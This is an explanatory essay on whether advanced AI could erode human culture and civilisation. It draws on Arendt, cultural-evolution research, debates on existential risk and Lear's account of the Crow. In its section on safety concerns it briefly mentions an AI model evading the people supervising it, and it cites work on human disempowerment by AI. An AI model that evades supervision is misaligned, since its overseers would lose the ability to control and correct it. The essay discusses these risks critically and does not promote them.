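# Whether advanced AI could erode human culture and civilisation

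## Society, culture and civilisation, and how each lasts

The worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could erode culture concerns people who are alive, healthy and rich, but whose songs, laws and science come from machines and make sense to nobody. In such a country, the hospitals could work and the shops could be full, while a court decides a case under a statute that no lawyer can explain. Engineers could build sound bridges using a theory of materials that no physicist has followed from beginning to end. Wedding guests could enjoy a song that a machine wrote that morning and that nobody will sing again. A doctor or an economist would find little wrong with this country, but some critics of AI think it would have lost something enormous. To explain what it had lost, they need separate words for the people, for what the people know, and for the arrangements that pass that knowledge on to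 their grandchildren.

A *society* is the people living together at a given time, with their institutions, economy and relations. *Culture* is what people learn from one another and pass on: language, skills, beliefs, norms, arts and customs. A *cultural product* is anything people make and pass on within a culture, including proofs and laws as well as ballads, rituals and ways of jointing timber. A *civilisation* is a large, long-lived body of culture, together with the institutions and practices that carry it from one generation to the next.

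None of these words has a settled meaning, and "culture" is probably the least settled. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, point out that some scholars use it for the whole of collective human experience, while others think it incoherent or impossible to measure. The definition above is close to one that researchers on cultural change use. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture*, define culture as information that people get from others by social transmission and that can affect their behaviour. This definition leaves open whether the information is true, beautiful or worth having, but it lets us test whether a piece of culture survives by checking whether people still learn it from each other.

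A society lasts as long as births and arrivals replace the dead and people manage to feed, govern and defend themselves. A culture lasts as long as people go on learning it, so it can outlast the society it came from or die out while that society survives. Roman law shaped the courts of states that did not exist when the empire fell. Cornish died out as an everyday language around 1800, when Cornwall's mines were booming. A civilisation also needs schools, courts, workshops, temples or something else that does their job, so that passing it on does not depend on scattered people happening to learn it.

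### Older senses of "civilisation"

In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias used "civilisation" to mean a slow refinement of manners in which self-restraint becomes second nature. He read centuries of European etiquette books and traced how people came to feel disgust at spitting or eating from a common dish. He also traced how they learned to hold back from violence as rulers took the use of force out of private hands.

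In *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922), Oswald Spengler argued that every great culture goes through something like youth, maturity and old age. He reserved the word "civilisation" for old age, when people in giant cities still organise and engineer but no longer create.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt comes closer to the present question in *The Human Condition* (1958), where she distinguishes labour from work. Labour meets the body's needs, and its products are used up in the process. Someone eats the loaf, and the baker has to make another. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and houses, which together form what she calls "the world" or "the human artifice", a setting that people build to outlast their own lives. Each generation enters it as strangers, and the previous generation has to maintain it for them. Arendt also saw that parts of this world need constant upkeep; a field,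 for example, stays a field only while people keep tilling it.

Arendt's own word is "world". Margaret Canovan made the link to civilisation in her introduction to the 1998 edition, where she put the importance of a durable world for "civilized existence" at the heart of the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* explains that when Arendt wrote of losing the world, she meant the shrinking of the public realm, where people speak and act together, in favour of introspection and private economic interests. A present-day critic of AI means something somewhat different.

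Still, one passage in her prologue comes close to describing the imaginary country. Writing in the year after Sputnik, she observed that physics had arrived at truths that scientists could write in formulas and prove by building things, but that nobody could put coherently into speech. If this turned out to be permanent, people would need machines "to do our thinking and speaking", and would be at the mercy of whatever their know-how made possible. One objection is that students learn quantum mechanics every year, and that mathematical notation is itself a part of culture that people teach one another. But this objection holds only while some people can follow the mathematics, so it doesn't apply to the bridge-builders whose theory no physicist has followed.

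This report defines civilisation as a durable world that outlasts its makers, an idea taken from Arendt, together with the people who keep that world in use. The definition includes the people because objects can survive their users. If a library stood for centuries after the last person able to read its books had died, much of Arendt's durable world would remain, but the civilisation would be gone, at least until someone worked out how to read the books again. Elias's sense of the word does not capture this loss, because a population could have refined manners and understand none of its own laws. Spengler's sense is even less suitable, because it makes decay part of the word's meaning and so rules out asking whether AI caused it.

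### How culture persists

Researchers on cultural evolution use three processes, loosely borrowed from Darwin, to explain how culture persists and changes. *Variation* is the existence of different versions of something in a population. People add to it when they invent, combine old things in new ways, or make mistakes. In *cultural transmission*, people learn cultural products from others and pass them on, with changes. *Selection* occurs when people take up some versions more than others because those versions are useful, are popular or fit in with what people already do.

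If a grandmother forgets the second verse of a lullaby and makes up another, there are now two versions (variation). Her grandchildren learn hers (transmission). Other families hear it and like it better (selection), and in fifty years hardly anyone knows the old verse. Brinkmann and colleagues sort the upheavals of Europe between 1300 and 1600 by the same three processes: gunpowder from China brought new variation, Gutenberg's press changed transmission, and the renewed taste for classical ideals changed selection. Chance also plays a part, as it does in genetics. Nothing in a culture persists on its own, because people have to learn every song and technique again in each generation, and some of the information usually gets lost.

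Many animals also learn from one another. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters gave them, but the tradition doesn't develop further. Human techniques keep improving for centuries. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compared this to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns one way and does not slip back. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improvement, and later someone improves it again. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) explains that this process produces things no single person could have invented, such as smartphones or the standard model of particle physics.

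Researchers long thought that only humans had such a ratchet, but that now looks doubtful. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) list four requirements: an individual changes its behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvements. They found evidence of all four in birds. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a homing pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a bird that did not know the way. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new novice, and repeated this through five "generations". The chains of pigeons ended up with shorter routes than pigeons that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout. Humpback whales may be another case, as their songs spread between groups and grow more complex over time, according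 to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024).

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that accumulation cannot be what sets people apart, and propose that the difference lies in the unlimited range of things that human culture can be about. Derex is more cautious about the animals, whose supposed ratchets typically lack sustained growth in complexity, and he reports that the dispute continues. In practice, the two positions are similar. The pigeons were shortening one route towards a fixed best answer, whereas people change the problem they are solving. Shipbuilders used the iron hinge from castle and cathedral doors to hang rudders, and the motor car created a demand for rubber tyres that nobody could have had before.

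It is less clear why people can do this. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes tests that Tomasello's team gave to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better than the apes only at learning from others. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* traces the ratchet further back, to the human capacity to act jointly, which lets a group pool what its members discover. Population size matters too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued from the history of Tasmania that small or isolated populations can lose skills that larger ones keep.

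People can preserve and even improve a technique without knowing why it works, simply by copying whoever seems to do best. This finding complicates the picture of a country whose culture "makes sense to nobody", though Derex treats the role of causal understanding as an open question. Every existing culture gets by with a good deal of ignorance. A bowyer need not know any mechanics, but can make a bow, tell a good one from a bad one, and teach an apprentice. It is hard to see how a technique could last among people if none of them could do any of these things. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) offers some experimental support for this where the technique comes from a machine. It uses the phrase "machine discoveries" for problem-solving strategies that people had not found for themselves. In a transmission experiment and a simulation,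 such strategies could last in a human population provided that, among other things, people could learn them, pass them on, and see that they worked better. The imaginary bridge-builders do not meet the learning condition, however good their bridges are.

### AI as a participant in culture

AI systems in late 2026 write essays, stories and computer code, compose songs, argue persuasively, tutor students and prove new theorems. They therefore affect cultural variation, transmission and selection, whereas the printing press mainly affected transmission. A chatbot adds a variant when it drafts a story, and it transmits culture when it teaches a child long division, as a parent or teacher would have done. A recommendation system affects selection by influencing which songs people hear. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which human preferences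 shape the models, the models interact with people on a huge scale, and these interactions change what both people and models produce next.

People disagree about whether to call such a system a tool or a participant. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. The comparison is a useful corrective to talk of alien minds, and it lets us draw on a long historical record. But it rested partly on a judgement that the systems of early 2025 were nowhere near being agents, and that judgement is now out of date. James Evans, who co-wrote the paper, now writes with Guilbeault and colleagues that the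 same model is both an instrument for reading a culture and "a new actor rewriting it". Any precedent from the history of print has to allow for the fact that presses did not write the books they printed.

### Safety concerns and meaning-based objections

Most public debate about the dangers of AI focuses on safety. A *safety concern* is a worry that AI will cause death, injury, catastrophe or loss of human control, through accident, misuse or the system's own aims. A model raises a safety concern if it helps someone make a weapon, or if it evades the people supervising it.

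The gravest safety concerns are about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning in a 2002 paper, and he included outcomes in which people survive but their prospects are permanently and drastically reduced. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out.

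A *meaning-based objection* to AI holds that, even if AI worked safely, it would damage what makes lives or ways of life worthwhile or intelligible. A clear example is *On Preservation*, an editorial in The Point, an American magazine of ideas. It complains that critics of AI have concentrated on lost jobs, inequality, and the energy and water that data centres use. It says these effects could be devastating for the people who suffer them, but finds it more disturbing that AI might undermine concepts such as merit, authenticity and deliberation, without which people could not argue coherently about jobs or inequality.

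One way to separate the two kinds of complaint is to ask whether each would still stand even if AI "worked safely", with no system ever killing anyone, helping a criminal or slipping out of control. The complaint about the statute that no lawyer can explain would still stand, while the one about the weapon would not. The test does not separate them perfectly, because Bostrom and Ord defined existential risk by lost potential as well as by deaths. If a population permanently lost the ability to understand and renew its own culture, Ord could reasonably call that an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died of it.

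## Harm to a society and harm to a civilisation

Famine, war and mass unemployment are *harms to a society*, meaning losses to the people alive at the time, such as death, poverty, injustice or disorder. A *harm to a civilisation* is the loss of a people's ability to understand, use, renew and pass on its culture, whether or not anyone dies or grows poorer. One can test whether an event has done this kind of harm by asking whether the people who come out of it can still do those four things with the culture they inherited.

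People understand a law if some of them can say what it requires and what it is for. They use it when judges decide cases by it, renew it when legislators amend it to deal with something new, and pass it on when students learn it. These abilities usually go together, but a society can keep some and largely lose others. Classicists understand Latin and teach it well, but almost nobody uses it for practical purposes, and it is renewed mostly by a few enthusiasts who coin words for things like computers. Not everyone needs every ability. Hardly anyone can read a tax statute, but tax law survives because some lawyers and accountants can.

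### What safety writers mean by "civilisational"

Books and papers on AI safety often mention civilisation, usually in a more material sense. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used "civilisational collapse" to mean an event in which society loses the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. The imaginary country whose laws and songs come from machines would not have collapsed in this sense.

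In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. They defined "societal-scale" risks as harms to large social systems, such as finance, or to nations and other large groups when the effects spread widely enough. They classed the collapse of civilisation as an existential risk, along with extinction and dystopian futures. Both experts and voters thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse. The paper also mentions "knowledge deterioration", which is closer to cultural loss, but groups it with algorithmic bias and concentrated economic power.

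*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a broader definition of irreversible civilisational collapse: the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for human civilisation. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies, so survivors who lost every present language and legal system but built a workable new order would count as having recovered. The paper treats permanent human disempowerment separately, and allows that it could happen to people who are alive and prosperous. This is much closer to the rich, machine-run country, but the definition concerns people's loss of influence over their future. They could in principle keep that influence and still lose their grasp of their own culture.

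These definitions suit people who are trying to prevent disasters, but they take for granted how people come to be human. John Hinkson, in Arena's *Watched Over by Machines of Blundering Guess*, thinks the wider debate has the same gap. He compares Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns about AI, with Oliver Hartwich, a classical liberal who welcomes it. He complains that both treat AI as an instrument of immense power and overlook how people become human, which he thinks depends heavily on growing up face to face with others. But Hinkson also says that technology has been reducing face-to-face life for at least three generations, so on his account AI would add to damage that began long before it.

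### Hard cases

The Black Death did enormous harm to European society but rather little to its civilisation. Between 1347 and 1351 it killed perhaps a third to a half of the people of Europe. Siena stopped work on a vast extension to its cathedral in 1348 and never finished it. But the survivors went on saying mass, arguing court cases and training masons. William Bateman, bishop of Norwich, founded Trinity Hall in Cambridge in 1350, partly to replace the educated clergy his diocese had lost. The translator John Trevisa wrote in the 1380s that English grammar schools had switched from teaching in French to teaching in English since the plague, and that their pupils now knew no French. This was a change in the culture, but English people made it themselves and understood it.

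In 1900 influenza and measles swept western Alaska, and Harold Napoleon, a Yup'ik writer, argued in *Yuuyaraq* (1991) that the deaths broke the transmission of Yup'ik culture. Many of the elders and healers who knew the ceremonies died, and the orphans were brought up by missionaries and schoolteachers who wanted the ceremonies gone. The death rate may not have been much higher than in fourteenth-century Europe, where the culture survived the Black Death. But Europe had tens of millions of survivors and many books, and no foreign power was waiting to take over its schools. Mass death seems to harm a civilisation when it removes the last people who know something, or when outsiders take charge of teaching the children.

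Harm can also run in the other direction, when lost knowledge leads to deaths. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795 and nearly rid itself of scurvy. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, whose juice gave sailors much less protection. Almost nobody noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and nobody knew why lemons had worked. Then men on the Arctic expedition of 1875–76 got scurvy, doctors came to doubt the value of citrus juice, and polar explorers were still getting the disease in the early 1900s.

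The decline of Cornish was a cultural loss among people who were mostly doing well. In 1549 the crown's army killed thousands of people in Cornwall and Devon who had risen against a new prayer book in English, but by the eighteenth century families were giving up Cornish mainly because English was more useful. They lost the ability to follow the *Ordinalia*, a cycle of medieval plays that crowds had watched in open-air theatres. They kept their mining skills and their style of wrestling, and they gained English literature and law. Whether there was harm depends on which body of culture is meant. The body of culture in Cornish ended, but its people joined another that they could understand, use, renew and pass on, whereas the citizens of the machine-run country have no such second culture to join.

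The importance of a burned archive depends on what people still know without it. In 1922, during the Irish Civil War, an explosion and fire in Dublin destroyed most of the Public Record Office of Ireland, including records going back seven centuries. This was a catastrophe for historians, but judges went on applying the law and parents went on telling stories, because they had not learned to do either from the archive. The fire at Brazil's National Museum in 2018 destroyed recordings of indigenous languages that no longer had any speakers. In one sense no ability disappeared, but people lost a chance to recover one. Enthusiasts revived Cornish in the twentieth century, and a few hundred people now speak it fluently, but the revival depended on manuscripts such as the *Ordinalia* that had survived in libraries.

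The test is about what a people can do, so it is a poor guide to the value of single works and can miss their loss altogether. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) mentions the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, which has not survived, and says that we would have reason to recover it if we could. That seems right, although nobody could point to an ability that Europeans lack because the book is missing.

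The Christianisation of Rome is a harder case. In 384 the senator Symmachus asked the emperor to put the altar of Victory back in the Senate house, arguing that the old rites had kept Rome safe. He failed, and in the following decade Theodosius banned sacrifice and the sacred fire of Vesta went out. Within a few generations nobody could perform the old state cult as its priests had. Yet Symmachus' chief opponent, Bishop Ambrose of Milan, was a trained Roman administrator who used Cicero as the model for his book on the duties of clergy. Augustine understood the old religion well enough to quote long stretches of the scholar Varro's account of it, and much of that account survives only because he did. Roman law and literature went through something more like renewal, while the religion of sacrifice ended, partly by force. Whether Roman civilisation as a whole was harmed depends on how large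 a part of it one thinks the religion was. Symmachus and Ambrose would have disagreed about that, and the test cannot settle it.

In the machine-run country, the society suffers no obvious harm, but the harm to the civilisation is about as great as it could be. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Lawyers might not know the law but be able to ask a machine about it, follow the explanation and notice when it was wrong. That would be fairly similar to looking something up in a treatise, so it is hard to call it a loss of understanding. Or people might read Shakespeare at weekends and teach him to their children, while living under laws that only machines understood. They could still do a good deal with what their ancestors left them, but their children would be the first to inherit a legal system that no person had ever understood.

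### Whether a civilisation matters apart from its people

Suppose that the citizens of this country are content. Some philosophers would say that in that case nothing bad has happened. *Ethical individualism* is the view that only persons can suffer harm, so that the loss of a culture is bad only so far as it is bad for them. One can set out the argument in three steps:

1. An event is bad only if it is bad for someone.
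2. Things can go well or badly only for a being with a life of its own, such as a person.
3. A civilisation has no life of its own beyond the lives of its members.

It follows that harm to a civilisation can only consist of harm to people. An individualist can still object to many cultural losses. For example, a grandmother whose grandchildren cannot speak her language has lost something. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka, who argues for minority rights on individualist grounds, holds that people need a culture to have meaningful options to choose between. An individualist may also think that understanding the world one lives in is part of a good life, in which case the contented citizens are worse off than they realise.

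The first step runs into a problem after several generations. Large changes in how people live also change who meets whom and which children are born. A century on, most citizens of the machine-run country would not have existed under any other arrangement, so it is hard to say that the arrangement was worse for them, a problem Derek Parfit drew attention to. An individualist can respond by comparing the lives of the different people who might have existed, but then one outcome can count as worse without being worse for any particular person.

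Nebel has doubts about the second step. He is inclined to think that things can also go well or badly for plants, works of art and friendships. He suggests that chipping a sculpture is bad for it and that grinding it up is worse. If so, it would be natural to say that a language does badly when children stop learning it. An obvious objection is that sculptures and languages have no point of view. Nebel quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who could accept that mountains fare better or worse by some measure but doubted that we have any reason to care. Nebel does not think that we owe concern to everything that can do well. Things can go well for the Nazi Party, for example, but it is not worth caring about for its own sake.

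Charles Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" challenged individualism in a different way, by denying that every good belongs to some individual. Rothfork goes through the argument in a set of teaching notes, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*. Taylor starts by separating plain events, such as a landslide, from events that have a meaning, such as a checkmate, which has one only because players share the rules of chess. He then claims that many good things are good in the way they are only because of a shared understanding. Next, he says that a culture is not a tool for getting such goods. A dam is a tool for preventing floods, and a run of dry years would do just as well, but nobody can become a good haiku poet without the practice of writing and reading haiku. He concludes that if these goods are worth having, people should foster the cultures they belong to "not as contingent instruments,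 but for themselves".

Taylor's claims about meaning are hard to deny, and he is right that nobody could replace a culture with some other means to the same goods. His conclusion is less secure, because something can be an essential part of a good without being good in itself. The glory of winning a duel, for example, depended on a culture of duelling, and few people want that culture back. Taylor could answer that his conclusion covers only goods worth having. But an individualist could then say that these goods are worth having because of what they do for people, and that we foster the culture for the people's sake.

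Even so, Taylor makes crude individualism hard to defend. One cannot work out the value of a civilisation by adding up what each member gets from it because, as Rothfork puts it, taking part in a practice changes what people understand and who they are. Some goods, such as friendship and self-government, also exist only between people. A machine might reach a just verdict in every case and still leave citizens with no share in ruling themselves.

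### Reasons to keep what already exists

Another defence of culture starts from the value of existing things themselves. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. A review of his essay collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three considerations behind the bias. People may value a thing because of its relation to them, or value it as the particular thing it is, and they should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape. A large enough gain could still outweigh the bias.

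The part about particular things matters most here because it does not depend on anyone's attachment. Cohen thinks that a museum that happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty. The argument's premises are that some things have value in their own right, and that anyone who happily trades such a thing for a slightly better one treats it as a container. Applied to a civilisation, the argument would mean that people have reason to keep their own music and law even if machines could produce better.

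Nebel accepts the first premise and doubts the second. He imagines someone who treasures a dress because Princess Diana owned it. She loses it but acquires another of Diana's dresses, which matters just as much for the same reason. It isn't obvious that she should regret the exchange, even though she never thought of either dress as a mere means. He also points out that nobody has reason to keep every sandcastle or chalk drawing forever. Other philosophers doubt that the examples need a conservative principle to explain them. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) observes that someone who cares only about producing the most value can explain many of them by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. On this view, a thousand-year-old ballad is worth more than one written this morning, other things being equal. *Conservatism Reconsidered*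 (2022) makes a similar complaint about the examples, but also describes a case that may favour Cohen.

Nebel also raises a problem that is worse for anyone worried about AI. A principle that protects existing things also protects their replacements, once they exist. His example is All Souls College in Oxford, which Cohen was very fond of. Suppose the college became, among other things, a Christian rock record label, and the fellows could still change it back. The principle gives them some reason to preserve the record label, but none to restore the college. Similarly, it would count against replacing human song with machine song today, but if that happened anyway, it could count against changing back in fifty years.

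Samuel Scheffler ties the reason for conserving to people's attitudes. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures that became his book *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent to this. A researcher seeking a cancer cure might well lose motivation, although she has always known that the cure could come after her death. To set aside grief for loved ones, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile, and apathy and despair spread as the last generation grows old, even though nobody dies early.

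His afterlife conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. If so, it matters to people that others will live after them, and in some respects it matters more than their own survival. He points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and world leaders have not treated this as a crisis.

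The conjecture is a prediction about how people would feel, and the evidence for it is a novel and readers' reactions. Scheffler acknowledges this and speaks only for those who share the attitudes he describes. He also needs people to lose heart in response to a reason. Someone who lost interest in her work because of a mineral deficiency would not think the deficiency showed that the work had lost its point, but she would think this about the end of humanity. That seems plausible for cancer research, where there would soon be no patients to benefit.

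The step from people to culture is harder, because the machine-run country still has plenty of people. Suppose that everyone will survive, but that within thirty days of your death they will stop understanding the laws, songs and theories you know, and rely on machines for new ones. A cancer researcher could carry on, since the cure would still save lives. A poet or someone compiling a Welsh dictionary would have much less reason to. Scheffler's account of tradition supports this narrower claim. He describes traditions as practices by which people try to preserve what they value beyond a single life or generation, and says that participants can think of their successors as people who will share their values. Participants in the machine-run country would have no such successors.

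He also considers whether the despair would just be disappointment, which people who had grown up knowing they were the last generation would not feel. He thinks even they would lack confidence from the start. That reply is less convincing for the loss of a culture, because children born into the machine-run country would have company, a future and other things to do, and they might not miss what they had never known. Scheffler's conservatism, as Nebel reads it, also gives people reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. Once people stopped caring about the old songs, they would no longer have that kind of reason to save them. Nebel finds this view too weak, because great works of art would be worth saving even if no one appreciated them.

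None of the three arguments proves that a civilisation matters apart from people. The best-supported conclusion is the more modest one that people who have a culture now, and who have spent their lives on things that make sense only if others carry them on, have strong reason to want it to continue. That reason weakens as the people who feel it die, but they are also the people who will decide how far to hand their culture over to machines, so it still applies when the decision is made.

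### Ranking peoples, and telling loss from change

Many readers will dislike the word "civilisation", and its history gives them good reason. The Covenant of the League of Nations described the tutelage of colonised peoples as "a sacred trust of civilisation". European governments used the word to rank themselves above other peoples, then used that ranking to justify destroying those peoples' languages and ceremonies. The Point notes that outsiders can still, if disputably, see the end of the old way of life of the Crow, a Native American people, as a loss that progress required. Someone who ranks peoples in this way will find it easy to overlook the loss.

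The test does not require ranking peoples. To apply it, one compares what the Yup'ik could do with Yup'ik culture before and after 1900, whether or not anybody thinks the mission schools taught something better. It applies even though there were only thousands of Yup'ik, and even if "civilisation" sounds too grand for a small people. Anyone who wants to resist a supposed improvement can equally appeal to the bias towards existing value. In *Placed*, Switzer (2023) uses Cohen's essay to decolonise philosophy, and reads it as an anticapitalist account of valuing. People do judge worth later, when they decide whether to regret a loss. Chinese women lost the skill of binding girls' feet and were right to let it go, but one can make that judgement about a practice without ranking peoples.

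The other objection is that all cultures change, so "loss" is just a name for changes that somebody dislikes. Latin, for example, changed into French without any generation in Gaul being unable to talk to its parents. Yet by 813 the bishops meeting at Tours were telling priests to put their sermons into the common speech so that congregations could follow them, and French people today cannot read Cicero without lessons. Comparing only the start and the end makes it look as though they lost a language, even though no step between them was a loss.

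A useful test is how well people understand the culture they live by, rather than how closely it resembles their ancestors'. French speakers today understand French as well as the Romans understood Latin. They can joke in it, correct a child's mistakes and invent words that others pick up at once. A people drifting towards the machine-run country might also notice nothing from one generation to the next, but each generation would understand a little less of its own law, science and music than the last. There will be borderline cases, as Rome shows, but people could in principle measure the difference between the two processes. The test is less useful for a population that understood everything machines made for it but no longer made any of it. That would be closer to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation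 in them.

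## When people survive but their concepts stop making sense

The citizens of the machine-run country cannot understand their own laws. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) described a different kind of loss, in which people remember their old idea of a good life but can no longer act on it. He wrote about the Crow, nomadic buffalo hunters of the northern plains whom the US government confined to a reservation in 1884. In the late 1920s their last great chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would not talk about anything after the move. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

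A good deal had happened in the ordinary sense, since Plenty Coups had taken up farming and testified before Congress. He may have been describing depression, but Lear sets that reading aside and asks what Plenty Coups could have meant if he was saying something true. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear said that he did not know what Plenty Coups meant and was not trying to find out. His book is therefore better evidence that a certain kind of loss is possible than that the Crow as a whole suffered it.

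### Why nobody could count coups

Crow warriors won honour by *counting coups*, a tally of brave acts such as striking an enemy with a stick, taking his weapon while he was alive, or stealing a horse tied up in his camp. In the act that matters most to Lear, a warrior planted a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy and had to hold that spot or die. Charles Taylor explained the purpose of this act in his 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. The Crow followed the herds, so their boundaries moved with them, and they needed their rivals to recognise those boundaries wherever they were.

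Much of the rest of Crow life got its purpose from war and hunting. Girls as well as boys had names that recalled a famous man's exploits, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. Baker (2008) observes in *Vulnerabilities of Morality* that even cooking a meal mattered partly as preparation for hunting or fighting.

On the reservation, the government outlawed war between tribes, and stealing a neighbour's horse became a matter for the police. Some young Crow still used the phrase "counting coups", and a young man could still push a stick into the ground, but this was no longer a coup because there was no enemy to recognise the boundary. Lear illustrates the difference with a woman who tries to order her usual buffalo burger. In one version, the waiter tells her that the last buffalo is dead. In the other, restaurants no longer exist, so nothing she could say to anyone would count as ordering.

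This loss is stranger than an activity becoming hard, illegal or unfashionable. A warrior who fails to hold his ground or gets arrested has still tried to count coups. If the Crow had only lost interest in war, any of them could have taken it up again. According to Lear, the reservation took away even the possibility of trying. People there could still reason about how to find food or whether to send their children to the white people's school, as Baker says, but they had no conception of a good life that they could live. The medicine woman Pretty Shield told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

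In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009) thought that Lear had conflated a way of life becoming impossible with its becoming unintelligible. He compared the first to losing the person you love and the second to falling out of love. A widower finds his old life impossible but understands it all too well, while someone who has fallen out of love cannot see what the attraction was and would be embarrassed to have the person back. Dreyfus pointed out that the diner in Lear's example could feel nostalgic in either version of the story. For her old life to become unintelligible, she would have to turn into a crusading vegetarian who cannot conceive of wanting a buffalo burger. *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse* (Taggart, 2015) accepts the distinction and adds that many ways of life have become impossible over the course of history, but few have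 become incomprehensible.

Lear (2009) replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* that the threat was to *practical* intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of understanding as theoretical. He explained in his preface to the German edition, *Radikale Hoffnung* (2023), that a Crow on the reservation could understand how earlier warriors had shown courage, and could miss those days, but could not use that understanding to work out what to do next.

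This seems a good reply, but it implies that the loss was less complete than "nothing happened" suggests. Later events also fit this milder reading. During the Second World War Joe Medicine Crow, a Crow soldier in the US Army, knocked a rifle from a German's hands in a French alley, fought him and let him go. When he came home the elders told him that this counted as a coup, according to NRA Family's *Throwback Thursday*. They could hardly have said so if the idea no longer made sense to them. More recently, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of arguing over how to run it, and a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear thought that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the words. A concept can apparently go largely unused for decades and come back, much as Cornish did, if people remember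 what it was for.

### The argument about AI

Lear's book is the model for the letter that the editors of The Point published in summer 2026, the one that complained of critics who think only about jobs, energy and water. They fear that AI could do to merit, authenticity, expertise and deliberation what the reservation did to counting coups. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A concept such as merit makes sense only within practices in which people do things themselves and others judge them for it.
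2. If those practices end, the concept can become unintelligible, even though the people who used it are still alive and nobody has argued them out of it.
3. The practices that sustain merit, authenticity, expertise and deliberation depend on people being able to tell human work and decisions from a machine's, and caring about the difference.
4. Unless people set limits to AI, they will lose that ability or stop caring, because companies offer it for every task and enthusiasts ask only whether the output "works".
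5. So, without limits, AI will make these concepts unintelligible.
6. People need these concepts to hold one another responsible and to argue about anything else, so this loss would go deeper than any material one.

The editors mostly discuss merit, but the other three concepts fit the pattern reasonably well. An apology is authentic if the person means it, which is hard to tell if a chatbot chose the words. We call a doctor an expert because she knows medicine and can answer for her advice, and we might not say this of someone who reads advice off a screen. A jury deliberates when its members weigh the reasons themselves. If twelve jurors each typed the evidence into the same model and reported its answer, they might reach the right verdict, but it would be odd to say they had deliberated.

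### Praising an essay

Suppose a teacher reads a sixteen-year-old's essay on *Macbeth* and writes "Well done, you've really thought about Banquo." She assumes that the student wrote it, and that he could have done it badly or not bothered. She also takes the essay as a sign of what he can do, so she will expect more from the next one. He has to assume that she read it and would not have written the same comment whatever he handed in. If all this is true, he has a reason to be proud, and his parents and classmates can understand why.

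Now suppose he got the essay from a chatbot. The teacher's praise is mistaken, but everyone knows what would have made it correct, which is why he hides what he did. This kind of cheating depends on the concept of merit, just as counterfeiting depends on there being real money.

At the next stage, teachers cannot tell whether a student or an AI wrote the work. Scarfe and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted essays and short answers written entirely by AI to the online exams of five psychology modules at a British university. The markers did not know about the test, and 94% of the AI submissions went undetected. On average, they also scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real students' work. "Well done" then carries much less information, and honest students suffer because their teacher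 can no longer be sure they deserve the praise. But she still wants to know whether they do, and she can hold a written exam in a hall or ask a student who wrote about *Macbeth* what he thinks Banquo suspects.

The loss that worries the editors comes only when nobody cares whether the student did the work. The teacher writes "well done" on an essay she knows a machine wrote, perhaps with the help of another machine, and means only that the text is good. The word "cheating" has no use, because there is no longer anything the student should have done himself. If he asks whether *he* did well, the teacher may not understand the question. He would be in roughly the same position as the young man with the stick, except that he might never have known anyone who could tell him what the gesture used to mean.

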